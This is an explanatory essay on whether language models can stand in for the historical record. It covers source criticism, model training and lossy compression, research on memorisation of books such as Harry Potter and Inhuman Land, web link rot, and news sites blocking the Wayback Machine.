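# Language models as lossy substitutes for the historical record

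## What a historical source is and how a language model differs from one

Historians learn about the past from what it left behind, such as letters, tax rolls, photographs and tools. Most other people learn about it from accounts that historians, teachers and journalists have based on those remains, and in the last few years they have also been able to ask a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then generates text of its own. OpenAI released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022, and a student who wants to know what happened on Saipan in 1944 can now get a fluent answer in seconds without opening a book or a web page. The answer is derived from books and web pages, but it is not a copy of any of them. How much information is lost, and whether anyone could later recover it, depends on what a source is and what a model does with one.

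### Testing a source

A primary source is a document, image or object that dates from the time of an event or comes from a witness to it. The *Guidelines for Primary Source Literacy* (2018), published by the Association of College and Research Libraries and the Society of American Archivists, describe such materials as original evidence. The surviving primary sources together make up the historical record, and nothing can replace it. Langlois and Seignobos made this point with the phrase "no documents, no history" in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1897), a manual for new students at the Sorbonne.

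A primary source can be wrong. Its author may have lied, misremembered or stood too far away to see, so historians test a document before they rely on it. Langlois and Seignobos begin by asking where it comes from, who wrote it and when. They call a document "good for nothing" if none of these questions can be answered. Historians then ask what the author could have seen, who was going to read the text and what the author stood to gain. They also check the document's provenance, which the Society of American Archivists defines as information about the origins, custody and ownership of an item or collection. A letter that has sat in one ministry's files since the week it arrived deserves more trust than the same letter from a dealer who will not name the seller.

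Much of this testing relies on details that nobody meant as evidence. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery. In this decree, the Roman emperor supposedly gave the popes power over the western empire. One of Valla's clues was the word "satrap", which he thought no Roman of Constantine's day would have used. Copying mistakes are just as useful, because scribes working independently do not all make the same mistake in the same place. An error shared by several manuscripts therefore points to a common ancestor. Langlois and Seignobos warn that three chronicles that agree about an event count as a single witness if two of the chroniclers copied the third.

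A summary of a source can be accurate and still leave out the details that show how the writer knew about an event. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, describes a diary entry that he gives to his history students at Georgetown University. A Japanese schoolgirl, whom he calls Setsuko S., wrote it on 20 August 1944 about the civilians who had killed themselves at the end of the battle of Saipan. The summary "a Japanese girl wrote in her diary in 1944 about the mass suicides on Saipan" is accurate, but plenty of readers would conclude from it that she was there. She was in the Japanese countryside, keeping the diary as school homework. Her entry opens with that day's newspaper and its report of a story in the *New York Times*, so her information had passed through the American press and then through Japanese propaganda. A student who reads the entry can work out how she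 knew about the suicides, but a student who reads only the summary can't, because it omits the newspaper report.

Sand then asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan. Neither his translation nor the privately printed Japanese edition is online. DeepSeek correctly replied that it had no verifiable source for such a diary. Gemini Pro said she was a typist on the island, and ChatGPT's answer included several lines of invented quotation. One question to three chatbots proves little about how often this happens, but the wrong answers mistakenly placed Setsuko on Saipan, as a careless reader of the summary would.

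### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a huge body of text through the model, much of it from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. For example, after the words "the battle of Saipan ended in July", the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, say "1944", and adjusts the model's parameters very slightly to make that token more probable in that position. The parameters are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that store everything it has learned. After trillions of such steps, they encode grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of reasoning ability.

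A language model's parameters do not record which pages shaped them. Kansa (2026), in *Archaeology in the AI Era*, counts provenance and context among the things lost when text is turned into statistical weights. A model can still name a book or an archive, but it predicts the name in the same way as the rest of the sentence, which is one reason some of its references do not exist. Much of the historical record also never enters pretraining. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) states that AI systems cannot access closed archives or undigitised material.

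After pretraining, a language model can continue text but is not yet good at answering questions. Developers improve this in later stages, called post-training, by showing the model examples of good answers and adjusting it towards answers that people or other programs have scored highly. Post-training also gives the model its tone and its tendency to decline some requests. Kansa worries that people reward the answers they like, which may not be the true ones. When someone uses the finished model, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones, so the same question may get different answers.

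Many language model products add retrieval. When a user asks a question, the software runs a search and copies the documents it finds into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them, often with links. A retrieved document still has an address, an author and a date, so a reader who doubts the answer can check it against the document. That check is possible only if the page is still there and the reader follows the link.

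### Lossy compression and the blurry JPEG

Suppose a parish clerk counts the burials in six successive weeks: 3, 3, 3, 3, 31, 5. He could save paper by writing "3 four times, then 31, then 5". This compression is lossless because anyone could rebuild the exact list from it. He could save more paper by writing "8 a week on average". The average is correct, but this compression is lossy because no one could rebuild the list from it or tell that 31 people were buried in one week.

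Lossy compression is widespread and mostly harmless. JPEG, the common format for photographs, drops shades of colour that the eye barely notices. A photograph compressed too far looks blurry, so anyone can see that fine detail is missing. A statement such as "8 a week on average" has no visible sign of lost detail.

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay for the *New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compares ChatGPT to a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three measured 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine had stored a single image for patches of the page that looked similar and printed it in place of each one. The wrong digits were crisp, which made them harder to notice than smudged ones. Chiang argues that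 ChatGPT stores the text of the web in much the same way. It keeps the gist, discards most of the wording, and fills the gaps with grammatical prose. On this view, its hallucinations, the plausible statements with no basis in any source, are like the false 14.13, and a reader can find them only by checking the original.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Call the text that a model has read so far *X*, the text that follows *Y*, and the model's internal representation of what it has read *Z*. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one of these reveals about another. The best possible lossy compression makes

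$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

as small as it can. In words, *Z* should carry as little as possible of what came before, except where that helps to predict what comes next, and β sets how much the prediction counts. They followed an open model, OLMo2 7B, through its pretraining. Its representations first took in more information and then shed what did not help prediction, slowly approaching the theoretical limit. Different models compressed differently.

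This result is narrower than the claim that a model is a compressed web. The measurements concern a model's temporary internal states as it reads samples of web text, and they approximate the context by runs of at most four tokens. They do not show which facts about 1944 survive in the parameters, but they do illustrate why a model loses information. Pretraining keeps what helps to predict text, and that objective does not protect the odd detail that a historian will want in eighty years.

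Chiang's comparison fails in several ways. A JPEG opens as the same picture every time, but a model's account of an event can change between sessions. Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. In one session she got the answer that Goebbels had mentioned the book in his diary, and she found the entry when she checked. In a later session she got the answer that he had never mentioned it. Historians therefore have no fixed copy to examine and correct once and for all. Chiang also wrote that nobody would ever recover an exact sequence of words, but models reproduce some texts nearly word for word, so the loss is less even than in a photograph.

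Of Chiang's arguments, the claim that models merely approximate has held up least well. It relied on GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, which got only ten per cent of sums with five-digit numbers right. Current models do such sums easily, and much harder mathematics as well. Chiang's own essay explains why this helps so little with history. A program that has worked out the rules of arithmetic, he writes, can rebuild a million sums without storing any of them. But no rule yields the area of a back room in a German house, or the whereabouts of one schoolgirl in August 1944. Facts like these have to be stored or looked up. A model's reasoning could probably improve greatly without making the model any less lossy about them, though better reasoning should at least make it more likely to indicate that a fact is missing.

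Chiang said he would drop the comparison if models could write text good enough to train new models. Developers do now train models on model output that they have filtered and checked. But this condition tests whether the text is useful, and text can teach a model to solve equations without being faithful to any document. Retrieval is a more serious objection, because a chatbot with a search tool may well find the original document for its user, whereas a JPEG provides no way to get back to the original photograph.

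### Four uses of a model

The harm a lossy account does depends on how people use it, and it does the least when they use the model to find sources. Waddington, who teaches at the University of Leeds, reports that AI tools led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known existed. A false lead wastes an afternoon, since the historian goes to the archive and finds nothing. The American Historical Association accepts a machine-made starter bibliography provided the student checks every reference and also looks for sources elsewhere. Looking elsewhere matters because checking exposes bad references but does not reveal good sources that the model left out.

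Other readers stop at the summary. The Association's sample classroom policy allows a student to begin with a model's summary of a book, but never to reproduce it in a literature review without reading the book. Nobody enforces such a rule outside classrooms. Kansa shows a summary from Microsoft's search engine Bing in which two very different dates for the Great Sphinx appear equally plausible. He reasonably doubts that people with a passing interest in archaeology will check.

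A model can also write texts that later readers take for sources, or for honest reports of sources. Kansa recounts that the consulting firm Deloitte delivered reports to clients that cited works that do not exist. In the nineteenth century Vrain-Lucas offered the mathematician Michel Chasles forged letters signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, but he had to make each one himself. A model can produce thousands of pages, usually for someone who doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The rule about copied chronicles applies to these pages too, so a hundred web pages that all derive from one model's answer count as one witness. Their common origin will be harder to detect than that of the chronicles, because a model words its answer differently each time and the pages may not share the mistakes that reveal copying.

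Finally, a model might be the only thing that survives. Chiang imagined someone about to lose the internet for ever, with room on a private server for one per cent of it. Faced with similar losses, historians still read some early scholars only because those scholars used documents that have since perished, and they can partly reconstruct a lost chronicle from two later ones that drew on it independently. Langlois and Seignobos say that a derivative text is worth whatever its sources are worth. Nobody could say what the sources of a model's sentence were, so its worth would be unknown rather than low. The model would be a first-rate primary source only on what machines of the 2020s wrote about the past.

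### The worry as a chain of claims

The fear that models will take the place of the record bundles several claims together:

1. People put their questions about the past to a model and do not go on to the sources.
2. The model's account omits or alters things that the sources contain.
3. Readers cannot tell from the account that anything is missing or wrong.
4. The sources become unreachable, because pages vanish, owners close them or nobody remembers where to look.
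5. Accounts written by models enter the body of text from which later readers and later models learn.
6. A later generation takes such an account for the record itself and has no means of correcting it.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Web pages were vanishing long before ChatGPT and would continue to vanish without it. A reader who never opens a source may still get a faithful account, if the software retrieves the right document and the model's answer sticks to it. Machine-written pages can multiply without fooling anyone if their makers label them. Even omissions that no reader notices can be repaired while the originals exist, and Chiang ends his essay by asking what use a blurry JPEG is to people who still have the original. The damage becomes permanent only if the originals are lost too. We can't yet observe whether later generations would then mistake a model's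 account for the record, so the evidence has to be indirect. It consists of what is happening to the originals now and what people are choosing to store in their place.

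## How much of a book survives inside a model

Llama 3.1 70B is a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, so outsiders can examine it far more closely than they can examine ChatGPT. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it can produce the rest of the 304-page book almost word for word. Meta also trained it on many other books, but it can reproduce almost nothing from most of those that researchers have tested.

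### Measuring memorisation

Machine-learning researchers say a model has memorised a training text when its parameters store the text so completely that the model can reproduce it nearly word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation book by book. It tests 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta used in pretraining.

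Their program cuts a passage of 100 tokens out of a book and gives the model the first 50. It then moves ten characters along and does the same again, so that *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The model does not have to write anything. Because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program can feed it the true text and read off, at each of the remaining 50 positions, the probability of the token that Fitzgerald actually wrote. Multiplied together, these numbers give the chance that the model would continue the passage correctly to the end:

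$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

Because these probabilities multiply, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if *p* is at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is demanding because it requires an average of about 87 per cent per token, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that.

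They checked this on books that the models could not have memorised. One was Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which came out in 2025, after Meta had finished training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being reproduced. They also tested Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers excluded whole copyrighted books from its training data, on a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could complete only a few short stretches, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which appear widely on the web.

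A book's extraction coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised passage. For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it is 96 per cent. It is still 43 per cent if a passage counts as memorised only when the model reproduces it correctly in at least half of all attempts.

Coverage alone doesn't mean that anyone could extract the book, since the test supplies 50 true tokens before every 50 the model has to produce. So Cooper and colleagues also had the model generate text on its own from the book's first few words, using a search that always kept the eight most likely continuations. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, where they typed in the next chapter's heading. They supplied nothing else, and the output matched the book with a score of 0.992 out of 1.

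Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the model produced American spellings, although the Books3 file is the British edition. The model therefore probably learned the text at least partly from American copies elsewhere in its training data. Manuscript scholars draw similar inferences from scribes' variants, but this one was possible only because the researchers had a real copy to compare with the model's output.

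### Which books survived

These are the coverage figures for ten of the 200 books in an early Llama model from 2023 and in Llama 3.1 70B. Meta trained both on Books3.

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, J. K. Rowling | 34.8% | 96.3% |
| *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill | 73.1% | 90.8% |
| *The Great Gatsby*, F. Scott Fitzgerald | 73.6% | 88.8% |
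| *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell | 67.3% | 81.2% |
| *Ulysses*, James Joyce | 1.6% | 76.1% |
| *A People's History of the United States*, Howard Zinn | 6.9% | 26.3% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey*, E. L. James | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| *Nixon in China*, Margaret MacMillan | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| *Guam: Past and Present*, Charles Beardsley | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| *Inhuman Land*, Józef Czapski | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the 200 books are like those in the bottom rows, with coverage under 2 per cent, and often little more than the copyright notice survives. The researchers chose half the books by hand, many for their popularity, and the other half at random, so the proportion that survived does not represent Books3 as a whole. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from the entire collection.

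The last row matters most to a historian because Czapski's *Inhuman Land* is the only witness testimony among the ten books, and none of its wording was extracted. Czapski was a Polish officer who searched the Soviet Union in 1941 and 1942 for thousands of comrades who had vanished from its prison camps, and the book is his account of the search.

The figures in this table are minimums, so a book that scores zero may still be partly stored in the model's parameters. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rises from about 12.5 per cent with a 50-token prompt to nearly 80 per cent with 800 tokens, because a longer passage of the real text steers the model towards the right continuation. In Coates's essays, however, there were whole stretches that the researchers could not extract at any prompt length they tried. Someone who has lost the book cannot use longer prompts anyway, because the text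 for them has to come from the book.

The differences between the columns are harder to explain. The memorised share of *Ulysses* rose from almost nothing to three quarters between two models of similar size by the same company. Pythia 12B, a smaller model that was also trained on Books3, memorised 0.4 per cent of *Harry Potter*. A list of the books a model was trained on is therefore a poor guide to which ones it has memorised. Larger models generally memorise more, and Meta's later models memorise more than its earlier ones, but Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why some texts are memorised and others aren't.

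### Probabilistic copies

Courts have begun to face questions such as whether Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because a company that distributes a model might be distributing every book inside it. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics. An English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data. Lemley, a law professor who has defended AI companies in several such suits, and Cooper, a computer scientist, point out that copyright law has never had to deal with an object that may or may not produce a work when someone asks for it. They call this a probabilistic copy. They expect American courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a book only if people can get the book out without much trouble, though they find this unsatisfying as policy.

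For a historian the function test is about right, but someone also has to know that the extracted text is correct. If a model reproduces a passage once in a thousand attempts, the passage is in the parameters by the measure above. Yet a reader who samples a thousand continuations gets 999 that contain errors, with nothing to mark the correct one. More recent work by the same group has found that a systematic search can often recover such passages nearly word for word in a single attempt, but the researchers knew they had succeeded because they could compare the output with the book.

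Lemley and Cooper also quote an earlier article in which Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann refine Chiang's blurry JPEG analogy. They describe the compression as mostly lossy, but lossless where the model has memorised a text exactly.

### Why predicting a text is compressing it

A model trained only to guess the next token ends up storing whole novels because prediction and compression are the same task. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, worked out the connection in 1948. Suppose that a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and that the sender wants to transmit a text in as few binary digits, or bits, as possible. Where the model finds the next token likely, a very short code is enough to confirm it, and a surprising token needs a longer one. The best length for a token of probability *p* is −log₂ *p*. A token with probability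 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. The whole text costs the sum over its tokens:

$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Anything that improves the predictions shortens the code, so pretraining shortens it for the training texts a little at every step.

The results for the books are also easier to read in bits. A 50-token passage at the 0.1 per cent threshold takes about ten bits to encode. In the 2025 novel, which the models were not trained on, every passage outside the notices and quotations took at least about 50 bits. In *Harry Potter*, 43 per cent of the text lies in passages that take one bit or less.

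A language model can be used to compress a book without loss, since a receiver with both the model and the compressed code can rebuild the text exactly. But someone who asks a chatbot about a book has the model without the code. If a passage takes almost no bits to encode, the chatbot can still reproduce it. If it takes 50 or 100, the chatbot fills in the missing information by picking among likely tokens, so an invented quotation can read as smoothly as a real one.

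### How much room there is

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used the same arithmetic to measure how much a model can hold. A model may predict ordinary text well because it has stored the text or because it has learned English. To rule out the second explanation, they trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Every sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and since the tokens follow no pattern, a model can predict them only if it has stored them. The number of bits the trained model cuts from the code therefore equals the number it has memorised.

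As the researchers added sequences, this number rose until it reached a ceiling. The ceiling grew with the size of the model, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they stored each parameter with twice as many digits, the ceiling rose only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, that rate gives

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 252 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 32 \text{ gigabytes}$$

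Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A model that can store about 250 billion bits has room for an average of about 0.017 bits per token of that text, or one bit for every 60 tokens. One bit can record the result of a single coin toss, and 60 tokens is about 45 English words.

The figure of 32 gigabytes is rough. The models in the random-sequence test had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so the largest was a 3,500th the size of Llama 3.1 70B, and Lemley and Cooper warn against treating 3.6 bits per parameter as a general fact about language models. Morris and colleagues also say that their method gives a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store information. But the conclusion would hold even if the true capacity were five times greater, because the model would still have only one bit for every 12 tokens, and it also has to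 fit grammar, languages and general knowledge into the same space.

But lack of space does not explain why a model loses any particular book. Shannon estimated that English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so the 270,870 characters of *The Great Gatsby* would need about 34 kilobytes, around a millionth of the total. *Inhuman Land* would also have fitted easily. Limited space forces a model to lose most of the text it is trained on, but something else determines which text it loses.

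### Fame and repetition

Morris and colleagues provide the strongest evidence about what determines how much of a text a model retains. In the second half of their work, they trained models on real web text after removing every duplicate. When there was little text, the models memorised all of it. As the amount grew past their capacity, they began to rely on patterns that many passages share. Eventually they could complete passages from their training data no more often than passages outside it. Such a model cannot recite a text that appeared only once among very many others in its training data.

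Real training data contain a lot of repetition, even after developers remove many duplicates. A famous book reappears in other editions, excerpts, student essays and pages of favourite quotations. Seven of the largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, from four companies, have memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online.

A check on little-quoted books supports the same conclusion. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. Its texts come mostly from a large collection of digitised library books and exclude authors who are often quoted online. To check that the models did not already know the answers, the researchers took 100-word passages from 16 of the books and blanked out 60 names that were either fictional or too obscure to work out from the context.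 They then asked four models to fill the blanks: two from OpenAI, one from Alibaba, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. The four models filled none of the 240 blanks correctly.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the 16 books were in these models' training data, so the test cannot separate text the models failed to retain from text they were never trained on. Underwood and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chang and colleagues, who found the risk of memorisation highest for books quoted frequently on the web. A book that nobody quotes is also less likely to be in the training data, so the two problems tend to occur together.

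A book can sell well without being famous in this sense. *Fifty Shades of Grey* sold in enormous numbers, but Llama 3.1 70B retains less than 3 per cent of its text, compared with 91 per cent of *On Liberty*. Mill's essay is out of copyright, so anyone may post all of it, and teachers and bloggers do. How much of a book a model retains probably depends on how often the text appears in the training data, though the jump in *Ulysses* shows that a developer's choices also matter a great deal.

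Archivists choose what to keep in almost the opposite way. When a ministry hands over its files, they ask what each series is evidence of, whether someone may need it to prove a right, and whether the same information exists elsewhere. They discard duplicates first, but may keep a register that nobody has opened for 50 years because it is the only one. Pretraining preserves none of that register's wording, whereas each extra copy of a widely duplicated text helps the model memorize it. As a store of exact wording, a model like Llama is therefore most reliable for works in the least danger of being lost, such as *Harry Potter*.

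Copying has always favoured famous works. Much of ancient literature is lost because scribes stopped copying it, and the authors taught in schools survived best. But an obscure work could still survive in full in a single manuscript. Lucretius's poem on the nature of things spent centuries in a handful of copies that hardly anyone read, until an Italian book-hunter found one in 1417 and recovered the whole poem. A model does not keep complete copies of obscure works for someone to find later. If developers train new models on its output, they start from what it kept, and rare facts become rarer.

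### Facts without wording

Wording is arguably the wrong thing to measure, because a model with zero coverage of a book can still store many facts about its subject. People who ask about the Polish officers want to know what happened to them, and a model may be able to tell them without being able to recite a paragraph of Czapski. Facts also take less room than prose, and a model can learn the same fact from a hundred pages that all word it differently. Morris and colleagues mention earlier studies which found that the number of facts a model stores grows in step with its size, including one that put the capacity at about two bits per parameter.

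Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey that was in its training data, and tried to extract the rest. The model wrote a different story, but its narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known as Sandman Slim, who had spent eleven years in Hell. Kadrey's hero has the same names and history, none of which were in the prompt.

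The reply is probably largely right about the main facts of well-known events, but much less so about obscure ones. The blanks in the Chronologic check were names, which are closer to facts than to style, and the models scored zero even with 100 words of context for each. A fact that appears in only one little-read book lacks the repetition across other pages that would help a model retain it.

Historians also need a text's exact wording. Valla could not have exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery from a summary. Without the original text, it is also hard to tell facts from inventions. The narrator in Llama's version of *Sandman Slim* also says that every twelve-step programme he ever joined threw him out. Nothing in the passage indicates whether that detail is Kadrey's or the model's, so a reader would have to check the novel.

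## News sites that closed their pages to the Wayback Machine

Readers can check a model's version of a novel against a printed copy, but many news stories appear only on the web, and often the only public copy is on the publisher's server. If the publisher deletes that copy or stops paying for the server, the story is lost unless somebody else has saved it. The largest collection of saved pages is the Wayback Machine, started in 1996 by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. It now holds more than a trillion dated copies of web pages. Since 2025, hundreds of news sites have tried to block its crawlers because their owners fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive.

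### How quickly pages vanish

For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled about 90,000 web pages from each year between 2013 and 2023. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly saves large samples of the web, so each had certainly existed on a known date. When the researchers tried to open them all in October 2023, a quarter were gone. The loss was 38 per cent for pages from 2013 and 8 per cent for pages from 2023, which Common Crawl had saved only about half a year earlier. About two-thirds of the missing pages were on sites that still worked.

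The researchers also checked the links in 50,000 English Wikipedia articles and found that 54 per cent of the articles had at least one dead link among their references, although only 11 per cent of all the references were dead. On American government websites, 21 per cent of pages contained a broken link, and city governments had the highest rate.

These counts are conservative because Chapekis and colleagues treated a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine error codes or no valid code. They did not look for pages that still open but now have different content, which *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) calls content drift. Historians may find drift more dangerous than dead links because it is harder to notice.

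In a larger study, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) found that about 65 per cent of 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first saved between 1996 and 2021 were dead in 2023. They counted any error as death, which partly explains why their figure is higher than Pew's. Half of the dead pages whose lifespans they could estimate had lasted 2.3 years or less. The median was 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for pages deeper inside a site, where news articles are. These medians leave out every page that is still alive, so they understate how long a typical page lasts.

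Garg and colleagues drew their sample from the archive's own index, so it can't show how many dead pages nobody saved. Pew's sample can. Sawood Alam, the Wayback Machine's research lead, looked up 5.4 million of Pew's addresses. He presented the work at a web-archiving conference in 2025 and set out the results in the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*:

| | Copy in the Wayback Machine | No copy there |
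|---|---|---|
| Page still online | 56% | 18% |
| Page gone | 16% | 10% |

The archive can therefore supply about six in ten of the dead pages. For the general web pages from 2013 it can supply only about four in ten. (Alam's summary says that the archive has rescued roughly 15 per cent of the dead pages, and the Internet Archive has repeated this elsewhere. It is a slip that undersells the result, because 15 per cent is a share of all the pages, dead and alive.)

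Six in ten is probably too high for the web at large. Pew got its pages from Common Crawl, whose recent crawls are also in the Wayback Machine, so the rescue rate for the last three years of the sample is almost perfect because of how the sample was drawn. Alam also checked only that a copy existed, without opening it. On the other hand, some of the missing pages may be in smaller archives, which he did not search. The 18 per cent in the top right corner matter most for future losses, because each of those pages will be lost if its owner removes it before anyone makes a copy.

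### What a block does

A site owner who wants to keep a crawler away usually begins with robots.txt, a short text file at a fixed address on the site. Two lines are enough:

```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler and the second puts the whole site off limits to it, but nothing enforces this. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard for these files, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The standard crawler of Archive-It, a service that the Internet Archive runs for other institutions, obeys the rules by default. But the Internet Archive ignored them when it copied American government and military websites at the end of the presidential terms in 2008, 2012 and 2016, in order to make more complete copies.

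A publisher that doesn't trust robots.txt to keep the archive's crawler out can set its server to recognise the crawler and refuse its requests. The New York Times confirmed to Nieman Lab, a journalism research site at Harvard, that it was "hard blocking" the archive, and late in 2025 it also added archive.org_bot to its robots.txt. Once such a block works, the archive gets no new copies of the publisher's pages.

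For many years, the Wayback Machine treated a robots.txt block as a reason to hide everything it had already saved from that site. Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, complained in 2017 that when a company failed and the new owner of its web address parked it and blocked search engines, the company's entire site disappeared from the archive's public view. The practice continued after that. A user on the forum WebmasterWorld quoted an April 2018 explanation from the archive that its system had recognised a block and automatically excluded a blog's old copies.

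A block hides archived copies without deleting them. In 2017 the owner of mike.pub lifted a block on another site as a test, and copies from ten of the previous eleven years appeared. The block had apparently been in place since at least 2003, so the archive had kept saving the pages while hiding them.

News publishers now use both kinds of restriction. The Wayback Machine displays a message that the Des Moines Register's address "has been excluded", so the paper's past copies are hidden too. The Guardian is less restrictive. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), it does not block the crawler but has its articles filtered out of the public interface and the API. The archive may therefore still be saving Guardian articles that the public cannot open. A later editor could ask the archive to release them, which will not be possible for Times articles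 that the archive never received.

### How many sites, and why

In January 2026 Nieman Lab checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 blocked at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper chain, owned most of those 241 sites. By May the total was 382, including 342 local sites, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez reported in Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*.

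The movement grew between January and May, but by less than these totals suggest. The reporters had added sites that were not in the first database and had started to count another crawler. Graham also told them that the archive does not use some of the crawlers that publishers name, including one of the two that USA Today's papers list. WIRED's count of 23 major news sites has the same weakness, since it relies on blocks against ia_archiverbot, which Graham says is not the Wayback Machine's crawler. A count of robots.txt files measures how many publishers want to keep the archive out. It is a poorer measure of how many pages the archive has missed, and it leaves out publishers that block only through server settings.

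Publishers object to AI companies more than to the archive. They want payment for articles used in training, and some are suing for it. AI summaries are also reducing their readership. The best argument for blocking the archive too comes from the writer Nick Heer, whom Nieman Lab quotes in *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). A newspaper can tell AI crawlers to stay off its own pages, but neither the archive nor the AI companies apply that instruction to archived copies, so the companies can still get the articles through the Wayback Machine. A Times spokesperson complained of "unfettered access" through it. The Atlantic also blocks the archive, and its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, worries about small developers as well as the big AI companies.

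The Baltimore Banner blocks only the archive, and for a different reason. It lets the crawlers behind ChatGPT and Claude read its site, but its technology chief, Biswajit Ganguly, told Nieman Lab that a chatbot might not credit or link to the Banner if it found a Banner story in the Wayback Machine.

When Nieman Lab asked in the spring, none of these publishers had confirmed that an AI company had taken its articles from the archive. Advance Local, which owns the Cleveland Plain Dealer and began blocking in August 2025, acted without such evidence, and so did The Guardian. In its *FAQ*, the Internet Archive cites Deck and calls the publishers' concerns unfounded. But Deck said only that the publishers had no direct evidence, which would be hard for them to get because someone who copies an article from the Wayback Machine visits the Internet Archive's servers and leaves no trace in the newspaper's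 logs.

If AI companies were scraping news through the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive would be the one to notice. Graham says it limits how fast anyone can download, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns, and that its terms allow only scholarship and research. He calls the Wayback Machine "collateral damage" in a conflict between other people. But the defences are under strain. In September 2026, the Internet Archive's *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) reported waves of high-volume automated traffic and apologised to human readers whom the protections had locked out by mistake. That traffic may not have come from AI companies, but it makes the publishers' fear harder to dismiss.

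It is more doubtful that the blocks protect anybody, because scrapers already take articles directly from the newspapers. In October 2026 the British group Reach told Digiday that scrapers had copied its content more than 100 million times in six months. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, a Financial Times executive described a single account that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from some 700,000 internet addresses. A scraper with those resources has little need for the Wayback Machine. Blocking the archive still has little downside for a publisher, because it mostly harms people who will want the articles in twenty years.

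### Since June 2026

On 1 June the Internet Archive publicised an open letter from the campaign group Fight for the Future asking news executives to let the archive keep their work. More than 200 journalists had already signed a statement supporting the archive. No large publisher seems to have announced an agreement to reopen its pages since then. The Guardian worked directly with the archive to put the newspaper's restrictions in place.

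Publishers have stayed focused on the AI companies. In October the Times and The Atlantic joined a coalition on AI licensing that now has more than 80 members, and USA Today sued OpenAI. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Times Lawsuit Accuses Brave Browser of Scraping Paywalled Journalism*, the Times sued the maker of the Brave browser, accusing the company of copying Times articles and passing them to AI companies through a search service. This is the same back-door complaint that publishers made about the Wayback Machine, but this time a publisher has made specific allegations in court.

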